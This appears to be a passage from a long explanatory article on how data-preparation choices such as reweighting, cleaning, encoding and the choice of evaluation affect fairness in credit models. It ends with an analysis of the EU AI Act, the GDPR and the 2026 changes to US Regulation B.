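If the lender merges first, the weighted approvals are 42 × 1.1 = 46.2 out of 62.4 in Y, and 8 × 1.1 = 8.8 out of 37.6 in Z. The gap in approval rates is 50.6 points, slightly wider than the original 50. A model can still learn to associate approval with any feature that distinguishes Y from Z, such as an address. The lender wouldn't notice this from its merged table, which looks the same in either order.

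Merging first keeps the weights close to 1, so Z has an effective sample size of 39.7 out of 40 instead of 23. But Z keeps its precision only because the weights barely adjust its data. A lender that wants a merged group column in its model can calculate the weights from the original four groups and merge afterwards.

### Steps that undo the weights

Kamiran and Calders' weights depend only on the number of records in each combination of group and label. Scaling or dropping a column doesn't change these counts, but deleting records or correcting labels does. Suppose four of Z's eight approved applicants left their income blank, and the lender deletes incomplete rows after reweighting. Z then has 4 × 2.75 = 11 weighted approvals and still 18 weighted refusals, so its weighted approval rate falls from 55% to 38%.

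Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019), in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, give a similar example with duplicates. Two of three women in a small dataset have a high income, but only one of three men does. Raising that man's weight from 1 to 4 brings the men's rate to 4/6, the same as the women's. The other two men, "Joe" and "Joseph", turn out to be the same person. If the analyst now deletes one of them, the men's rate jumps to 4/5. Had the analyst removed the duplicate first, a weight of 2 would have been enough. (Giving the merged record the sum of the two old weights would keep the rates equal, but Joe would still count twice.)

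The tests of step order used the Adult and German Credit datasets, with added duplicates and malicious records designed to mislead the model. The table shows accuracy and the ratio between two groups' shares of favourable predictions, where 1 means equal shares. The groups are men and women in Adult, and older and younger borrowers in German Credit.

| Steps | Adult: accuracy | Adult: ratio | German Credit: accuracy | German Credit: ratio |
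|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 0.05 | 62.8% | 0.65 |
| Reweighting only | 73.1% | 0.40 | 61.4% | 1.01 |
| Reweight, remove malicious records, remove duplicates | 78.6% | 0.38 | 66.2% | 0.83 |
| Remove malicious records, remove duplicates, reweight | 78.0% | 0.68 | 65.7% | 0.87 |

Reweighting last gave a much better ratio on Adult but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On German Credit the order mattered less, and reweighting without any cleaning came closest to equality. These preliminary results come from a linear model on deliberately damaged data, and there is no indication of how much they vary between runs. The arithmetic supports reweighting last more strongly than the experiment does. Tae and colleagues built the same order into their cleaning system, MLClean.

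Reweighting can also interfere with a later step. If the lender target-encodes the group column using the weighted labels, all four groups get the value 0.55, because the weights were chosen to make the groups' average labels equal. The column is then constant, which has the same effect on the model as deleting it. In the earlier example with W and X, deleting the group column after reweighting widened the gap in average scores from 2 points to 11.

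| Step after reweighting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Scale numbers or drop columns | Weighted approval rates stay equal |
| Merge groups | Weighted approval rates stay equal |
| Delete incomplete rows or duplicates | Rates usually become unequal |
| Correct labels | Rates usually become unequal |
| Target-encode the group with weighted labels | Rates stay equal, but the group column becomes useless |

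### Isolating the effect of one step

In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan measured the effect of a single step in a pipeline, which is a sequence of preparation steps followed by a classifier. They trained the pipeline with and without the step on the same data, then compared the two models' predictions for the same test records. Most classifiers need categories in numerical form, so a step that encodes them can't be left out. The researchers compared such steps with one-hot encoding instead.

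For demographic parity, the score of a step is

(change in the disadvantaged group's share of favourable predictions) − (change in the advantaged group's share).

In one German Credit pipeline, the SelectKBest filter turned favourable predictions into unfavourable ones for 1.1% of the supposed women and 3.6% of the supposed men. If no predictions changed in the other direction, its score is −1.1 − (−3.6) = +2.5 points, in favour of the "women". (The dataset doesn't really record sex, so this only illustrates the calculation.)

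A step's score is the pipeline's signed gap with the step minus its signed gap without the step, so the score describes the step in that pipeline and may not hold in another.

Biswas and Rajan applied the method to 69 steps in 37 pipelines, most of them from the data science site Kaggle, and ran each experiment ten times. Most steps had some effect on fairness.

- **Deleting incomplete rows.** In data on the passengers of the *Titanic*, 20% of rows have a missing value. Pipelines that deleted these rows became less fair, while two that filled the gaps with averages or the most common values did better.
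- **Creating or coarsening features.** One *Titanic* pipeline extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from names, which created a large gap between men and women. An Adult pipeline that merged levels of education and divided age into bands also became less fair.
- **Replacing categories with integers.** This affected fairness in German Credit and *Titanic*. In one case the column was a surname, with 667 different values among 891 passengers.
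- **Resampling to balance the labels.** This had the largest effects of all and increased unfairness in three of four datasets.
- **Scaling.** Most methods for putting numerical features on a common scale made little difference.

Seventeen steps noticeably improved accuracy or the F1 score, and these had moderate to large effects on fairness. Most steps that barely changed performance had little effect on fairness either.

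Some of the results are doubtful. Scaling had opposite effects in two German Credit pipelines, one using a random forest and the other a nearest-neighbour model. A random forest uses only the order of a feature's values, which this kind of scaling preserves, so the effect in the random forest pipeline was probably chance. The researchers also concluded that ProPublica's filtering of the COMPAS data was harmless, but they measured only gaps between racial groups. The filter removed a larger share of men than of women, and they didn't test whether it affected men and women differently.

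They also suggest choosing a later step to offset the bias of an earlier one. In a nearest-neighbour model for German Credit, discarding records to balance the labels favoured the advantaged group. Rescaling every feature to between 0 and 1 had the opposite effect, and adding it narrowed the gap more than any other scaling method. Leaving out the harmful step is simpler, and offsetting it seems fragile, since two unrelated side effects may stop cancelling out when the data or the model changes.

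### Flaws in the evaluation

Before comparing steps or orders, an analyst needs an evaluation that doesn't itself distort the results. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, inspected the code of a well-known comparison of fairness methods by Friedler and colleagues and found several problems:

- The code chose settings for the fairness methods by their results on the test set, so the final figures could look better than they should.
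- It tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models they modified at default settings.
- It deleted incomplete records, although a lender still has to decide about applicants who leave a field blank.
- It handled missing values before splitting the data. This is harmless when the code only deletes rows, but if someone switches to imputation, information from the test records leaks into training.
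- It did not fix the random seeds used for splitting, so nobody could reproduce the same splits.

The researchers then ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit, with and without tuning the ordinary models. Tuning often made the models more accurate and their fairness more consistent across splits. The researchers therefore think that poor tuning may explain much of the instability in earlier studies. Poor tuning can't explain all the instability, because German Credit has too few young borrowers for precise measurements, however well the analyst tunes the model.

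In another experiment, on the promotion exams of 118 firefighters, logistic regression without scaling often had an accuracy below 50%, while decision trees were unaffected. If a fairness comparison leaves out scaling, one of its models may therefore not be working properly.

The FairPrep software enforces a fixed order: resample (optional), handle missing values, transform the features, apply a fairness method such as reweighting, and train. It learns every transformation from the training records and then applies it to the rest. The order has one weak point. If a user balances the data in the first step and deletes incomplete rows in the second, the deletion can upset the balance. (A newer benchmarking tool, which *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) describes, is also called FairPrep. It trains a model on the original data and another on the processed data, and compares them.)

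### 61,440 ways to build a model

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) tested many choices together instead of one at a time. They used a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every combination of plausible choices and examine the full range of results. Their models used Folktables data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute.

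They considered nine decisions:

- whether the model sees race, sex, both or neither
- which small racial groups to drop from the training data
- whether to scale numerical features
- whether and how to divide age into bands
- whether and how to divide income into bands
- how to encode categories
- which of four types of model to train
- how to split the data into training and test sets
- what cut-off to use for a positive prediction

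Together these give 61,440 combinations. The equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible, and had almost no correlation with performance (0.15 with the F1 score). The table shows how much of the variation in the equalized odds difference each decision explains.

| Decision | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How to split the data | 37.5% |
| Split and cut-off in combination | 31.3% |
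| Cut-off | 8.1% |
| Any other single decision or combination | Under 1% each |

Hiding race or sex from the model, dropping small groups from training and changing the encoding each explained at most 0.5% on its own. The options for splitting the data differed only in whether the training and test sets had matching proportions of labels, racial groups, both or neither. It would be strange if the choice of split mattered so much more to people than whether the model uses their race.

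### How much of the variation comes from tiny groups?

The most likely explanation is how the study measured unfairness. It used the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up 0.01% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 people, that group would have ten members, and a test set with a fifth of the records would contain about two of them. If only one of the two has the favourable label, the group's true positive rate is either 0% or 100%, and who that person is depends on how the data was split.

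This would also explain why the split interacts with the cut-off. One cut-off, which singled out 10% of people, gave the least fair models with one type of split but the fairest ones, on average, with all the others. Suppose the model singles out 15% of the relevant people in every large group. The gap is then 15 points if the one person in the tiny group isn't singled out and 85 points if that person is, so a single prediction can change the gap by 70 points.

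The researchers repeated the analysis with five other random seeds and found similar shares of variance, but this doesn't rule out chance. If every model with the same type of split shared one test set within each repetition, the type of split would look important every time, because it would determine which few people represented the smallest group. A more informative check would be whether the same type of split gave the fairest results each time.

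In a second study, they varied only the evaluation of the same models. They either kept the nine groups separate or merged them into a majority and a minority, and either kept or excluded small groups. They also used the full test set or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens, which gave 28 evaluations of each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds differences were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.8% they covered the full range from 0 to 1. One model had a difference of 0.64 in the standard evaluation and 0 in another.

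Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for picking the evaluation that makes a model look fair, and their results show how easy this is. The results are much weaker evidence that the models' treatment of people varies so widely, because some of the 28 evaluations include groups too small to measure and others hide them. Uncertainty intervals for each group would help to separate real variation in treatment from the effect of including or hiding small groups. A gap of 0.9 that rests on one person would have an interval too wide to support any conclusion.

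### Rankings on the Bank dataset

The Bank dataset, which records a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, shows how preparation choices can affect a comparison between models. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* examined nine papers that used the dataset and found seven different combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and grouping. The researchers then trained 13 models on each version of the data and ranked them by their average results over ten splits. The F1 rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 between versions, compared with the 0.04 mentioned earlier for the fairness rankings.

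There are several reasons to expect an unstable fairness ranking here, and not all are flaws in the papers. The versions don't all compare the same groups, and a model that treats younger and older customers alike won't necessarily treat married and unmarried customers alike. The models also differed less in fairness than in performance. The average gap between the best and worst model was 0.10 for fairness and 0.20 for F1, so small errors could more easily reorder the fairness ranking.

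The measure was also noisy. The paper calls it the equalized odds difference, but its formula includes only true positive rates, which makes it the equal opportunity difference. True positive rates are calculated only from the customers who said yes to the bank's offer, about 12% of those in the data. Rankings by demographic parity, which uses everyone's predictions, were more stable. This agrees with the researchers' explanation.

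### Automated searches for a fair pipeline

If nobody can predict how the choices interact, a computer could search through the combinations. This extends automated machine learning (AutoML), which tries out models and settings and keeps the best. Earlier fairness-aware versions mostly searched over models and their settings. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) widens the search to include which records and features to use and how to prepare them.

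Their program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best pipelines found so far. It tries to minimise

0.8 × prediction error + 0.2 × unfairness,

where unfairness is the average of three gaps: demographic parity, equalized odds, and the area between the groups' ROC curves, which plot true positive rates against false positive rates at every threshold. They compared this with a search for performance alone on Adult, the Bank data and a dataset of credit card customers, giving each search 30 minutes and producing 150 pipelines per dataset. On average, fairness improved by 14.5%, predictive performance fell by 9.4%, and the pipelines used 35.7% less data.

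The fairness gain comes with substantially lower performance, and it isn't clear how much of the gain is real. The program measures the largest gap across every combination of protected attributes, such as age, race and sex in Adult. Some categories contain 0.1% of the records or less even before they are combined. A search that compares many pipelines by such a measure will tend to favour those that happened to do well on a few people. The final test on separate records guards against this, but the test figures for tiny groups are also noisy. The search also has no rule against discarding records from small groups, so someone should check which records it removed.

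A search also can't determine which groups to consider or which measure of fairness to use, so Simões and Correia leave the choice of protected attributes to the user.

*Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a study in which lay people gave their views on how to build a pipeline. Their choices generally led to fair models that performed well, and were especially good at preventing analysts from leaving out parts of the population.

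### A defensible order of work

No order guarantees a fair model, but some orders avoid known mistakes. The lender could proceed like this:

1. **Fix the groups and measures for the evaluation.** It should do this before seeing any results, and store the original group column separately so that later merges can't affect it.
2. **Correct errors that it can verify, and remove duplicates.** This comes before the split, because otherwise the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.
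3. **Split the data,** keeping the proportions of group and label similar in each part where numbers allow.
4. **Learn every transformation from the training records alone.** This covers replacement values for blanks, limits for outliers, merges of rare categories, encodings, and the choice of features.
5. **Calculate any fairness weights last,** from the original groups, once no further step will delete records or change labels.
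6. **Train the model, then prepare the test records with the same transformations.** The lender should keep incomplete test records, and leave out the weights because real applicants don't have any.
7. **Report results for each original group,** with intervals, next to the results of reasonable alternatives.

If the lender repeats the experiment on several splits, it has to redo steps 4 to 6 from scratch for each one. It also needs a third set of records for choosing between pipelines, so that it doesn't use the test set to make that choice.

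Small groups make it difficult to split the data into training and test sets. A test set with a fifth of the lender's records would contain only one or two approved applicants from Z. Five-fold cross-validation would test all eight of them once, though eight is still very few. Repeating it with different random splits would show how much the results depend on the split, but wouldn't add more applicants.

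To report alternatives, the lender can start with the choices it was least sure about. Five decisions with two options each give 32 pipelines, which take little compute to run on a dataset of this size. If X's true positive rate is lower than W's in all 32, the conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. If the gap changes direction between pipelines, the lender should report that. It shouldn't publish only the pipeline with the smallest gap.

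Researchers don't always need to analyze every combination in larger sets of alternatives. In the multiverse study, a random 1% of the combinations, or about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly, but it gave a poor ranking of the minor ones. Reevaluating one finished model in several ways takes even less computation because it requires no retraining.

The list of alternatives should include the software's default settings. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a paper on multiverse analysis in social science, sorts decisions into three types: which data to analyse, how to turn them into measurements, and which statistical method to use. It found that many of these decisions were defaults that researchers had never explicitly chosen, such as a learning rate or what to do when a model fails to converge. In data preparation, a toolkit may silently delete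 incomplete rows, or an encoder may replace categories with arbitrary integers.

Other people can check these choices only if the lender writes them down. Published studies often don't document theirs fully. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* examined 262 prediction experiments and found that for half of them, readers couldn't be certain which features the model used. For 16%, they couldn't work out what the model was predicting. Code was available for only 39% of the wider set of 280 experiments.

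A useful record would name the version of the dataset, the label, the features and the protected attributes, and list every step in order with its settings and random seed. It would also give the number of rows from each group before and after each step. If the lender's record shows that deleting incomplete rows shrinks Z from 40 people to 31, a reader can see that the loss needs an explanation.

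## What the law asks of data preparation

A lender can't reweight its records by ethnicity, or report error rates for each ethnic group, without knowing people's ethnicity. But data-protection law restricts collecting this information, and anti-discrimination law restricts using it. A lender may therefore not be allowed to keep a protected attribute, even when it has good statistical reasons to. The European Union and the United States handle this conflict differently, and both changed their rules in 2026.

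### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A lender that builds such a system for its own use is both the "provider", who is responsible for how the system is made, and the "deployer", who uses it.

Article 10 sets the rules for training, validation and test data:

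- **Paragraph 2** requires suitable practices for preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation. Providers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.
- **Paragraph 3** requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
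- **Paragraph 4** requires providers to take account of the setting in which people will use the system, such as its geography.

The article doesn't specify a fairness measure, threshold or test. Ceccon and colleagues hoped to fill this gap with their data bias profiles. They also note that the Act treats representation as central, although label bias mattered more in their experiments.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 can also conflict, because automatic cleaning can make data more complete but widen the gaps between groups, as it often did in Guha and colleagues' study.

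### Sensitive data and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A lender can therefore weight its records by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs an exception to weight them by ethnicity.

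One exception covers laws that serve a substantial public interest. The AI Act contains such a law for finding and correcting bias. It used to be Article 10(5) and is now Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) inserted. Article 4a permits processing only as far as strictly necessary, and only if all of these conditions hold:

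1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider uses state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
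6. The provider's records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data would not have been enough.

The rest of the GDPR still applies on top of these conditions.

Meeting the duty to delete sensitive data can take more than removing the group column. In the lender's data, all eight of Kamiran and Calders' weights are different, so a weight of 2.75 identifies a person as a member of Z. If the groups are ethnic, keeping the weights would leave the sensitive information in the file. Target encoding has the same problem, since a value of 0.20 also identifies Z.

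Deletion also makes monitoring harder, because bias can return as the pool of applicants changes, and the lender would then have to justify collecting people's ethnicity again. The fourth condition may hinder outside audits, because Article 4a doesn't define "other parties".

### What the omnibus changed

The 2026 regulation began as the "digital omnibus on AI", a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

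Article 10(5) permitted only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of risk scores for people applying for public permits. It does not require the newly covered providers and deployers to look for bias.

The Commission had also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies advised against this in January 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the legislators restored the stricter test.

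The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 10.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias (Article 4a) | Summer 2026 |
| Article 10 for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, a European lender may therefore use ethnicity to look for bias if it meets the conditions, but Article 10 doesn't yet oblige it to look. A credit model that is already in use by December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether retraining on differently prepared data would count as such a change. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

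The GDPR and the EU's equality directives already apply. The directives prohibit direct discrimination and neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group without good justification. A separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and in housing law in 2015.

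The main federal law on lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the act, included an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice that hurt one group more than others could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

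Regulation B also generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, though mortgage lenders have to ask. Checks for racial gaps in other loans therefore often rely on guesses about applicants' race.

Suppose the lender's groups are racial and its model uses postcodes, which partly reveal race. If the model predicts equally well without postcodes and approves more people from group X, the lender has a strong reason under the effects test to drop postcodes. If predictions are much worse without postcodes, the lender can defend keeping them. Dropping postcodes is unlikely to be disparate treatment, because the model still applies the same rule to everyone, although an opponent could point to the racial motive.

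Reweighting is harder to classify. In the earlier example with job status, a model trained on reweighted data with the group column gave people with steady jobs a score of 75% if they were in X and 66% if they were in W. That is disparate treatment, since applicants who differ only in race get different scores. Without the group column, people with steady jobs in both groups get 67%. The question is then whether using race to set the training weights is unlawful by itself.

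| What the lender does | Disparate treatment? | Disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a proxy without intending to disadvantage anyone | No | Possibly, if a less harmful model would do the job as well |
| Drops the proxy | Probably not | Less likely, if approvals become more even |
| Reweights by race and deletes the group column | Disputed | Less likely, if approvals become more even |
| Reweights by race and keeps the group column | Yes | Less likely, but this is no defence to disparate treatment |

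### How federal policy changed

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change mainly on the wording of the statute. The employment and housing laws contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", while the credit law only prohibits discriminating "on the basis of" protected characteristics. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report under which courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decisions.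 The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the change as contrary to 50 years of consistent authority.

Under the new rule, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. A lender that keeps postcodes without that intention no longer violates Regulation B, even if an equally accurate model would approve more people from X. The change removes one of the main legal reasons to compare pipelines and choose the less harmful one.

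The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders asked the agency to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to add guidance. The new text of Regulation B therefore neither prohibits these checks nor expressly protects them.

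The rule also narrowed special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders serve people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms. As CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains, these programmes can no longer select people by race, colour, national origin or sex. (This part of the rule concerns programmes run by for-profit lenders.)

Disparate impact remains part of US lending law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that it still applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home mortgages, so the change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and many car loans. State laws also remain in place. The article singles out New Jersey, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. Using a postcode column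 could therefore be lawful under Regulation B but unlawful under state law.

The federal rule may not last either. Four organisations sued on 27 May 2026, arguing that the statute itself covers disparate impact. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

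### Is reweighting by group itself unequal treatment?

Those who think so can point out that an approved applicant from X counts as 1.375 people in training and one from W as 0.917, purely because of their groups. The lender does this to change who gets loans, and in the weighted data X and Z gain while W and Y lose.

The CFPB makes a similar argument against disparate-impact liability in general. It says that fear of being sued pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, and so to treat similar people differently. It cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, and Justice Scalia's remark in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that disparate-impact rules place "a racial thumb on the scales". (The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, so a private lender's own choices fall mainly under statutes.)

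The new wording of Regulation B might also apply to reweighting, because it covers the intent to advantage people as well as the intent to disadvantage them. If the weights make a model rely more on features that are common in X, an opponent could call those features proxies.

On the other hand, the weights apply to old records of people who are no longer waiting for a decision. If the lender leaves the group column out of the model, new applicants with the same features get the same score regardless of race. If loan officers wrongly refused people from X, training on their unadjusted decisions would carry the original disparate treatment into the model.

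*Ricci* also gives this side some support. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was unlawful without strong evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But it also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Choosing weights before anyone applies seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results.

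Commenters who defended the effects test added that credit, unlike college admission, isn't a contest for a limited number of places. They also complained that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders using protected characteristics to avoid liability. The first argument is a weaker defence of Kamiran and Calders' weights, because Kamiran and Calders designed the formula for cases in which favourable outcomes are limited.

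The comparison with test design is the better argument, but the formula sets every group's weighted approval rate to exactly 55%, and aiming at a number is different from giving everyone a fair opportunity. A lender would be in a stronger position with evidence that its labels were wrong, but it could then correct the labels instead and might not need race-based weights. The Supreme Court has never ruled on reweighting training data.

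In the EU, Article 4a recognises that correcting bias can require data on ethnicity, but it doesn't settle whether a particular correction is direct discrimination under the equality directives.

### Who decides which groups exist

Even where the law lets a lender use data on race, the categories on the form people filled in limit which groups the lender can compare. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes comparability between federal datasets as one of the directive's aims.

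Some fairness research uses racial categories from earlier versions of the directive. The Adult dataset, from 1994, has a single category for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, as the 1977 standard did. The 1997 standard separated them. The two broader levels of detail that Wang and colleagues compared match these two standards.

In its latest revision, OMB (2024) added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom the old standard counted as white. It also made "Hispanic or Latino" an option in a single question instead of asking about it separately.

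Adding a category can reveal an existing gap. Suppose 40 of the 700 people in W are Middle Eastern or North African, and the lender approved ten of them. Their approval rate is 25%, against 62% for the rest of W and 40% for X. With the old form's categories, the gap between W and X is 20 points, but the largest gap between the three groups on the new form is 37 points, even though no decision has changed. Nobody can recover the distinction from old records that contain only the broad category.

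Comparisons over time also become less reliable. Someone who used to tick both "Hispanic" and "White" may now tick only "Hispanic", so a change in the form can change a group's approval rate.

The future of the new categories is uncertain. OMB (2025) confirmed that the revision remained in effect but gave agencies more time to adopt it. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were considering not using the new categories. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans, and left the other deadlines unchanged. Agencies have until 2029 to start collecting data in the new way, so researchers will probably have to combine old and new categories for years.

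The GDPR protects data on "racial or ethnic origin" without listing groups, so a European lender has to choose its own categories. The strict necessity test favours a few broad categories, but a lender needs finer ones to measure how a model treats small groups. A lender that wants the finer categories should record which differences the broad ones would hide.
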